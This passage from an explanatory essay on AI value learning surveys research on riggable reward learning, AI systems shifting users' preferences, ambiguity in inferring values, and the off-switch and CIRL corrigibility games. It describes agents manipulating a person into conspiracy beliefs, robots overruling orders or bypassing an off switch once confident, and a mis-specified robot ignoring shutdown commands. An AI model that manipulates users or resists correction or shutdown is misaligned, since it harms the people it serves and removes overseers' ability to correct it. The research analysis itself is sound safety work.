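The same incentive appears if an agent adopts whatever view of insects Alice reaches after talking to it. If she decides that they matter, the agent can earn 10 points, and otherwise at most 6. It earns 8 on average if it talks to her honestly, and 10 if it persuades her that insects matter whether or not they do. Unlike in the cases of corruption discussed earlier, the agent doesn't have to take over her keyboard or any other channel, because it can persuade her by arguing for only one side.

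Armstrong and colleagues suggest a counterfactual remedy. An agent told to "maximise the reward that will be written in this envelope in an hour" has an incentive to write in the envelope itself. If the goal is instead the reward that people *would have written* had they never switched the agent on, nothing it writes can change the goal. The drawback is that people could not safely modify the process while it runs, since that would almost certainly make it riggable. Designers would have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely in advance. The remedy would also exclude any insight that Alice could reach only with the agent's help.

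### When people themselves change

In the parents example, the agent influences which goal it adopts. An agent may also influence what a person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process by making a person's reward function part of the state. An action can then change both the world and the way the person judges it.

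In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first, Bob would rate being shown one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates the next one at +100. An AI that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings at each moment accepts the first loss to get the later gains. Over three rounds, converting Bob yields −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 points.

Planning less far ahead removes this incentive but creates others. An AI that looks only one step ahead may show clickbait, because the user's disappointment comes later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each:

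| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Changing the person can pay |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores earlier objections completely |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early views |
| Natural shifts | What the person would have thought without the AI | Rules out improving on that |
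| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if the AI doesn't alter how their views develop | May leave almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Less capable, and still prone to clickbait |
| Privileged reward | A single reward chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every reward function the person might come to have | May permit only inaction |

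Even following a person's initial wishes can change the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it. An AI that optimizes for his initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he now rates every day at −10.

The most cautious objective allows a policy only if every reward function the person might come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among those policies, it picks one that can't be improved for one reward function without making it worse for another. Bob's original self objects to any exposure to conspiracy theories, so the AI leaves him alone. If doing nothing is worth 0 on both of Alice's moral views, the rule permits both donations and gives no reason to prefer either. If the insect project also had a cost that made it worth −1 on the second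 view, the rule would forbid it, no matter how much good it did on the first.

Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics alone isn't enough to identify manipulation. The numbers in Bob's example could equally fit a course of exercise that he dreads at first and later values. Their analysis assumes that the AI already knows every possible reward function and how each one changes, so better inference wouldn't solve the problem.

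Kanwal and Tran reply that the cautious rule would often recommend inaction, and that influence is unavoidable and not always bad. They propose maximising an estimate of a person's well-being within several limits. One restricts conflict between the person's short-term wants, goals, identity and deeper values. Another, *reflective endorsement*, restricts how dissatisfied the person would be when looking back from the end. Reflective endorsement alone would allow Bob's conversion, because the converted Bob approves of it, so the proposal depends on its other requirements, such as well-grounded beliefs and bounds on manipulation. Kanwal and Tran sketch the mathematics but don't test the method, and someone would still have to decide how strict each limit should be.

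The problem grows when many people influence one another. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that alignment methods assume values are stable, since they either target a fixed set of values or personalise to a user's current preferences. It studies a population rather than one user, and examines how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment, the pattern of social connections and differences between people.

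### Keeping options open and deferring to reflection

Waiting is the simplest protection when Alice might still make up her mind. Settling the insect question is worth 2 points, so the AI should delay the donation if it expects to lose less than that by waiting. Suppose each week of delay loses half a point. If Alice has a 50% chance of settling the question each week, the expected wait is two weeks and the expected loss is 1 point, so the AI should wait. If the chance is only 10%, the expected wait is ten weeks and the expected loss is 5 points, so the AI should fund the clinic now. If an advisor will never settle the question, waiting for an answer means funding neither option.

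Kosoy gives a general test of whether an AI has closed off valuable options. The test compares two courses of action. The first follows a safe baseline policy until a chosen event, such as the end of the year, and the second follows the AI until then. Both then switch to the best policy according to the user's beliefs. The AI's *dangerousness* is the value of the first course minus the value of the second. If the baseline leaves Alice's money in the bank at no cost, and she will have settled the question by the end of the year, the first course is worth 8. If the AI has already paid for the clinic, the second course is worth 6, so the AI's dangerousness is 2.

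Kosoy argues that an AI could keep this number low by predicting the user's answers and checking its predictions on randomly chosen questions. She also sees a serious obstacle, because if people have to hear opposing arguments before their answers can be trusted, the AI can't be certain that no further rebuttal would change their minds.

An agent that defers to reflection serves the values Alice would hold after learning more and thinking longer. Carroll and colleagues classify this as a privileged reward, and cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, *coherent extrapolated volition*. The approach works well when Alice doubts which values are right but every reasonable course of reflection would lead her to the same answer, because the agent then has something to discover and no reason to steer her. It works poorly when she has no settled values to uncover. If her answer depends on which book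 she reads first, for example, someone has to choose the order, and an agent that chooses it can control which values she ends up with.

### Inferring one value from another

Alice may have firmer views on related questions, and the agent can use them. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that many values follow from more basic ones. He has never had to chase a scorpion out of his bedroom, but anyone can predict that he wouldn't want one there, because it would threaten his health. His formula for the value of an outcome o is

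V(o) = r(o) + sum over other outcomes x of Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is the value o has in itself. The impact is how much o changes the expected value of x, according to the person's own beliefs. Suppose Miriam rates catching flu at −100 and believes a vaccine cuts her risk from 30% to 10%. Its impact is then −10 − (−30) = 20 points. If she rates the injection itself at −5, she values being vaccinated at 15. An observer who sees her get vaccinated can infer that she wants to avoid flu.

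The method could fill the gap in Alice's proxy reward. She never mentioned lava, but if keeping the robot intact is worth 300 points to her and she believes that lava would destroy it, then driving into lava is worth about −300. An agent that knew this wouldn't need a pessimistic prior or a worst-case rule to avoid lava. An ordinary reward function can't support this inference because it records how much she values each thing, but not why.

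de Font-Reaulx argues that evidence from neuroscience strongly supports this structure, although he offers a framework and tests no learning system. The structure helps with doubts about derived values, such as whether Alice would want a new vaccine, but it can't decide between two basic ones. If her doubt is about whether insects matter in themselves, the uncertain quantity is r, and the formula carries the same uncertainty into everything that affects insects. Kanwal and Tran's evidence also raises the possibility that some basic values are less stable than the formula assumes.

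False beliefs create another difficulty, which de Font-Reaulx leaves open. Suppose a man rates the enjoyment of smoking at 5 points and serious illness at −100. He believes that smoking raises his risk of illness by one percentage point, so he values it at 5 − 1 = 4. If the true increase is 20 percentage points, smoking is worth 5 − 20 = −15 by his own basic values. An agent that treated his beliefs as calibrated, as Corollary 1 requires, would buy him cigarettes. An agent that corrected his beliefs in its own calculations would refuse without telling him why. The agent could instead tell him the real risk and let him decide, which would change his beliefs about smoking but not his basic values.

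## Separating values from mistakes in the guidance

The smoker bought cigarettes because he underestimated the risk. An agent that saw only his purchases could just as well conclude that he knew the risk and cared little about his health. To choose between these explanations, it needs an assumption about how people get from values to choices.

### One behaviour, many explanations

In the softmax rule, β multiplies the values, so a person with reward function R and parameter β makes exactly the same choices as a person with reward function −R and parameter −β. A negative β describes someone who is more likely to choose the option they value less. On the map with two routes, an Alice who dislikes grass values the dirt route at −6 and the grass route at −10, so at β = 1 she takes the dirt route with probability 0.982. An Alice who values the routes at +6 and +10 and has β = −1 takes it with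 the same probability. The robot cannot tell the two apart from any number of choices, even though they want it to take opposite routes.

Hardly anyone is like the second Alice, but false beliefs can create the same ambiguity in ordinary people. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a poker player with a strong hand who calls a bet by Bob, an unusually confident opponent. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. The two goals are exact opposites for this hand, but both lead her to call.

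Armstrong and Mindermann separate a person's behaviour into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) is the policy they follow. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore its reward function and always return the observed policy.

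This ambiguity is worse than the degeneracy that Ng and Russell found. If people always acted optimally, an agent could remove most of that degeneracy by watching them in enough different environments. The ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe remains even when the agent knows in advance what the person would do in every situation. They also include a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about an agent that doesn't know the reward function. Whatever policy the agent follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

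### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether an agent could do the same. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

A program for (p, R) becomes a program for (−p, −R) with the addition of two minus signs, where −p is the planner that reverses a reward function before using it. The two explanations are therefore about equally simple, although they recommend opposite actions. Some absurd explanations are also close to the simplest possible:

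| Explanation of the person's behaviour | What an agent serving those values would do |
|---|---|
| They value nothing and would act this way whatever they valued | Anything, since nothing matters |
| They want to do exactly what they do at each moment | Copy them, mistakes included |
| They want to do anything except what they do, and always choose worst | Whatever they would not do |

Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. These three contain little else, but a believable explanation must also describe the person's biases, which are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Suppose a believable explanation takes 100 bits more than an absurd one. If the prior probability halves with each extra bit, the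 odds against the believable explanation are about 10³⁰ to 1. No observation can improve those odds, because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are simple in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They only conjecture that believable explanations are more complex. Their evidence is that people disagree about what is rational, across cultures and even with their own earlier judgements, and that nobody has found a simple formula after centuries of trying. They also find that the problem persists when a program's running time counts as part of its complexity.

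Their own reply is that modest assumptions may be enough. People infer each other's wishes every day and often agree about them, so they must share some assumptions beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a small set would let an agent infer the rest from data. They point to an early attempt that starts with a softmax planner and adjusts it to fit someone who errs systematically.

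I think the reply handles the absurd cases. Few people would dispute the assumption that β is positive, and it rules out the possibility that Alice secretly loves grass. But it leaves open how large β is, which options Alice knew about and what she believed. The agent needs more specific assumptions about those, which are much easier to get wrong.

### The wrong rationality parameter

Suppose Alice writes the grass-averse proxy for the two-route map, and the robot again gives grass weights of 0 and −3 equal probability. The value of β that the robot assumes decides how much it learns:

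| Assumed β | Chance of this proxy if the weight is 0 | Chance if the weight is −3 | Posterior for −3 | Longest detour worth making around two cells of grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.450 | 0.599 | 0.57 | 3.4 steps |
| 1 | 0.119 | 0.982 | 0.89 | 5.4 steps |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 1.000 | 0.99995 | 6.0 steps |

The last column is for a robot that maximises expected reward and loses a point for each step. It crosses the grass to avoid a four-step detour if it assumes β = 0.1, but takes the detour if it assumes β = 1.

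Overestimating Alice's care does more damage than these detours show. Suppose grass is harmless and her β is really 0.1, so she writes the grass-averse proxy 45% of the time by accident. A robot that assumes β = 5 becomes 99.995% sure she dislikes grass. If she then writes the indifferent proxy for an identical lawn, it becomes 99.995% sure she doesn't. With the correct β, its posterior for −3 after both proxies would be 0.49, because two choices this careless reveal almost nothing about her values.

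The damage also depends on how the robot uses the evidence. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove that a robot takes the same actions whatever positive β it assumes if it acts on the *maximum likelihood estimate*, the weights that make the person's choices most probable. A wrong β only scales all the estimated weights up or down together, which doesn't change the best action. In the table, −3 explains Alice's choice better than 0 in every row. A wrong β can change the actions of a robot that averages over its posterior, because β determines how much the evidence counts relative to the prior.

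But a robot that acts on a single estimate gives up the uncertainty that protected it from lava. The proof also applies only to a person whose mistakes follow the softmax rule.

Even a perfectly careful person does not always teach the agent much. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that there is a limit to what a choice can reveal if every action that is best under the true goal is also best under another goal. Suppose the candidates for the grass weight are −3 and −1. At −1 the two routes tie, so Alice takes each half the time even if she makes no mistakes. If she takes the dirt route, the posterior for −3 rises from one half to two thirds, and no increase in β can raise it further.

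### A missing feature

Milli and colleagues model a person who gives a robot one order per round. The robot infers the person's reward from the orders and decides each time whether to obey. The inference can fail badly if the robot has no feature for something the person cares about.

Suppose a robot considers only the length of a route, and Alice can choose a route of four, six or ten steps. The shortest one crosses her flower bed, so she orders the robot to take the six-step route. Four steps would be best if she disliked long routes, and ten if she liked them, but no weight on length makes six the single best choice. The robot therefore treats her order as a mistake and may drive over the flowers, however often she repeats it.

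In simulations with ten actions per round, robots that lacked relevant features disobeyed so often that the person could have done better with a robot that followed every order. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than a robot with the right features would have, but with enough orders they still learned to do as well as possible. Hadfield-Menell reports in his thesis that a robot with an incomplete model of preferences may keep taking suboptimal actions no matter how many orders it receives.

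Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to notice that it is missing a feature. It obeys every order for the first ten rounds. For each order, it checks whether the maximum likelihood estimate from that order alone would have led it to obey. With the right features, the answer is nearly always yes. If the answer is often no, the robot stays obedient from then on. In the simulations, this check helped robots that lacked features and did not hurt the others. The check works for flowers because Alice's orders look inexplicable without them. It would not work for lava if the first ten rounds contained none, since all her orders would then make sense without it.

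### Mistakes that repeat

Inverse reward design uses a single model of designers' errors, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it treats the errors as independent. Suppose Alice doesn't mind grass but starts every reward function from a template that penalises it. She writes rewards for five lawns like the one above and never removes the penalty. At β = 1, each proxy that penalises grass multiplies the robot's odds that she dislikes it by about 8.2. After five, the odds are 38,000 to 1, even though all five proxies repeat the same mistake.

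The robot can avoid most of this error without any information about the template. If it assigns a 10% probability to all five proxies repeating a single choice, the odds fall to about 77 to 1. These odds are still too high, but a few contrary observations could now reverse the robot's conclusion.

People repeat mistakes for psychological reasons too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues on people who plan short-sightedly or discount the future inconsistently. Their repeated errors mislead an agent that expects errors to be random. If someone breaks a diet every evening, such an agent takes each lapse as further evidence that they don't want to lose weight.

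### Options the person never had

Choosing one thing over another reveals a preference only if the person knew about both. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they haven't noticed a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

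Suppose the cheap pack is worth two points more to the shopper, but the robot considers it equally likely that the expensive pack is worth two points more. The shopper buys the expensive pack. If the robot assumes the shopper compared the packs, then at β = 1 the purchase raises its probability that the expensive pack is worth more to them from 0.5 to 0.88. If the robot knew the shopper had seen only one pack, its probability would stay at 0.5.

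Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes on four grid maps with lava and a goal, and gave the robot wrong assumptions about which routes the person could have shown. The robot tended to become overconfident when it assumed too few possible routes and underconfident when it assumed too many. The median regret was zero for every kind of error they tested, because the robot's beliefs usually didn't shift enough to change its route.

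Some failures were severe, which the averages don't show. The worst came when the person's real options only partly overlapped with the robot's list, and the best option was on the robot's list but not available to the person. Suppose Alice has to choose between routes worth 0 and −5 to her, while the robot thinks she could have chosen routes worth 0, 5 or 10. She takes the one worth 0, which is the worst route on the robot's list, so the robot concludes that her preferences are the reverse of what they really are. Regret in such cases could be ten times the maximum for the most similar kinds of error.

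Freedman and colleagues also prove that some errors cancel out. If the person would make the same choice from either of two sets of options, and the robot is equally likely to mistake either set for the other, then its expected regret relative to a robot that knows the right set is zero. This is because the gain from one mistake equals the loss from the other.

Real errors may well be biased in one direction. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as real people might, because "goal" suggests the end of a journey. The robot's model of the person also included a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The best demonstration the person could give was long and crossed lava. The robot drew the wrong conclusions from it, and its regret was 0.666 in a task where reaching the goal was worth 2.

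### False beliefs about what the agent did

An evaluator can also misjudge what they see. In a 2017 experiment, people evaluated videos of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to be holding it, and the evaluators approved. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating such approval as feedback on the behaviour the evaluator believed they saw. If the agent knows that the evaluator thought the hand was holding the ball, it can learn that grasping is good and stop hovering in front of the ball.

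They describe behaviour by a list of features, each present to some degree:

actual value = sum over features of (actual amount × value per unit)

feedback = sum over features of (amount the evaluator believes is present × value per unit)

An agent that knows what the evaluator believed can infer the value of each feature from the feedback, but the feedback doesn't always determine every value. Suppose the evaluator gives 10 points to every video in which they think the hand touched and grasped the ball. Touching and grasping are worth 10 points together, but touching alone could be worth anything. If the evaluator also gives 1 point to a video in which they think the hand touched the ball without grasping it, grasping must be worth 9. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if every mixture of features that can occur is a linear combination of the evaluator's beliefs across all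 the videos.

The method requires knowing the features the evaluator thinks in and their beliefs about every video, and Lang and Forré concede that nobody has an exact list of either. They show that a richer model can replace the exact one if a linear map converts its features into the evaluator's. They suggest building the richer model from a large pretrained AI model, but they have not tested this.

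A wrong model of the evaluator's beliefs can also create errors. Suppose the evaluator saw that the hand was only in front of the ball, and approved because it was getting closer. An agent that assumed the evaluator had been fooled would wrongly attribute the approval to a belief that the hand had grasped the ball. Here too, different combinations of values and beliefs can explain the same feedback.

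### Which errors are harmless

Joar Skalse centres *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* on these errors. He argues that the agent's model of how people act on their preferences will always be somewhat wrong, since anyone with a complete account of human behaviour could use it to build human-level AI. Inverse reinforcement learning may still be workable if small errors in the model lead to only small errors in the inferred reward, but he thinks researchers should probably give up on the method if they can lead to large ones.

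Answering the question requires a measure of how far apart two reward functions are. That measure should depend on whether they rank policies in the same order, because the difference between their numbers can be misleading. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the numbers enormously but leaves the best policy the same. If one reward function gives dirt 0.001 points more than grass and another gives grass 0.001 points more than dirt, their numbers are almost identical, but they rank dirt and grass in opposite order.

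By this standard, a wrong β is harmless to Milli and colleagues' maximum likelihood robot, because it only rescales the weights. Reversing the sign of the reward is the most harmful error possible. A missing feature is harmless as long as it never determines which of two policies is better, so an agent may not discover that the feature matters until it moves to a new environment.

Other errors are harmless in some choices and harmful in others. One of Skalse's examples is an agent that assumes people discount the future at a constant rate when they give extra weight to the present. Suppose a pastry gives Alice 6 points of pleasure today and 10 points of stomach ache tomorrow, and she counts anything after today at half its value. She eats the pastry, because 6 − 5 = 1. Asked a week ahead, she would refuse, because both effects count half and (6 − 10)/2 = −2. An agent that assumes she counts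 all days equally sees her eat the pastry and infers that the pleasure outweighs the ache, so it stocks her kitchen with pastries. The assumption would do no harm if the pleasure and the ache came on the same day.

A good fit to the data does not guarantee low regret either, a point made in the subtitle of one paper that Skalse lists. Alice's proxy, for example, fits her own maps perfectly but still sends the robot into lava.

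### The off switch

If errors are unavoidable, people need to be able to correct the agent. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks when an agent would have a reason to let them. In the game, a robot can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. Only the human knows the action's value, and switching off is worth 0.

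A rational human stops the robot only if the action is harmful. The robot shares the human's goal, so it never loses by waiting, and it gains if it thinks the action could be either good or harmful. The gain depends on the human's decision carrying information. If the switch went off at random, the robot would do at least as well by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off.

Suppose an action is worth 10 points if it is good and −20 if it is harmful. The table shows the robot's expected value if it acts at once, waits for a rational Alice, or waits for an Alice who chooses by the softmax rule with β = 0.2. The softmax Alice wrongly stops a good action 12% of the time and wrongly allows a harmful one 2% of the time.

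| Chance that the action is harmful | Act at once | Wait for a rational Alice | Wait for a softmax Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.7 |
| 0% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 8.8 |

As the robot grows more confident, it gains less by waiting for a rational Alice, and once it is certain, it gains nothing. With the softmax Alice, it does better to bypass the switch once it thinks the chance of harm is below about 6%.

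Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a formula for the case where the robot's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to wait = σ² × (average responsiveness) − |μ| × P(correction)

Responsiveness is how much the human's probability of allowing the action rises with each extra point of value. A correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from the human's knowledge, and the second is what it would lose if corrections were random. With no uncertainty, the first term is zero and only the loss remains. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes the balance as delicate, since a robot that is too certain of what an irrational human wants has less reason to let them switch it off.

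This is sometimes the right result. For example, a self-driving car with a toddler on board shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. In the researchers' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from, so designers can't fix the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible.

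The game also leaves out other sources of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another way to learn what the human wants might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

### Obedience declines as the agent learns

Milli and colleagues prove that if a person is not perfectly rational, a robot with the right model can achieve more reward for them by sometimes disobeying. As the robot learns over many rounds, it obeys less often, until it follows only the optimal orders. The less rational the person is, the more the robot eventually gains by overruling them, although it also takes longer to learn their values because their orders are noisier.

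Armstrong and Mindermann worry that, by this argument, a robot that served an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from that person. Milli and colleagues want robots eventually to decide intelligently when to obey, but recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now because their models of people will be wrong. A maximum likelihood robot tends to obey at first, since it follows the first order if at least one robot that acts on an estimate of the person's reward would.

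### When the model is confidently wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can remove a robot's incentive to accept correction. In Carey's game, an action is worth 2 points if a hidden number is 0 and −50 if it is 1, and the two are equally likely. A safe alternative is worth 1 point. The robot learns about the hidden number from the human's orders, but in a tenth of cases a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot computes 54 points instead of −50.

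The faulty robot thinks the action is worth either 2 points or 54. Both are better than switching off, so whatever it has learned about the hidden number, it ignores an order to shut down. In 5% of games the sign is wrong and the hidden number is 1, and the robot loses 50 points. These games reduce the average by 2.5 points, and the robot can't earn more than 2 points in any game, so the human loses points on average whatever orders they give.

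The result is consistent with the theorems on obedience and the off switch, because those theorems assume that the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct. Carey's robot has false beliefs about the reward that no order can change.

The obvious fix is to require the robot to shut down when told to. The human can then order the safe alternative first and a shutdown after it, which earns 1 point from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the robot can reach its goal by a path where nobody can press the button, the faulty robot takes that path. A large reward for shutting down makes even a sound robot seek shutdown. Carey also tries making the reward for shutting down equal to what the robot expects to earn by carrying on. This works if avoiding the button leaves the robot worse off, but it fails if avoidance brings even a trivial benefit, such as spare parts from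 the button.

### Would a better prior prevent this?

A defender of uncertain agents can reply that Carey's robot should have been uncertain about whether there was a sign error, and that an order to shut down would then have been evidence of one.

We can check the reply with a small calculation. Suppose Alice gives the wrong order 1% of the time. If the faulty robot starts with a 10% probability that its sign is wrong, a single shutdown order lowers the expected value of carrying on to about −38 points, and the robot stops. If it starts with 1%, carrying on still looks worth about 2 points, so it ignores the order. The threshold is about 1.1%. A second order would persuade the more confident robot too, provided that Alice's mistakes are independent and the harm hasn't already happened. A robot that is certain its sign is right will ignore any number of orders.

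So the defence works for errors that somebody has thought of and taken seriously enough, and Alice lacked that foresight about lava. Carey objects that the agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Nobody can compute with a prior that broad, so programmers would have to use approximations, which would also need to be free of mistakes. He would rather rely on one small module that people can verify than on an entire prior. His own examples show that the module must also give the agent no reason to avoid it.

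A prior can also be too broad. Suppose the robot considers Alice's β as likely to be negative as positive, where a negative β means that she orders the opposite of what she wants. Her order to stop is then equally probable whether carrying on is good or disastrous, so the robot learns nothing from it. With a 10% chance of a sign error, carrying on still looks worth about 23 points, and the robot drives on. To learn anything from her order, the robot has to assume that she probably means it, and it cannot infer this from her behaviour.
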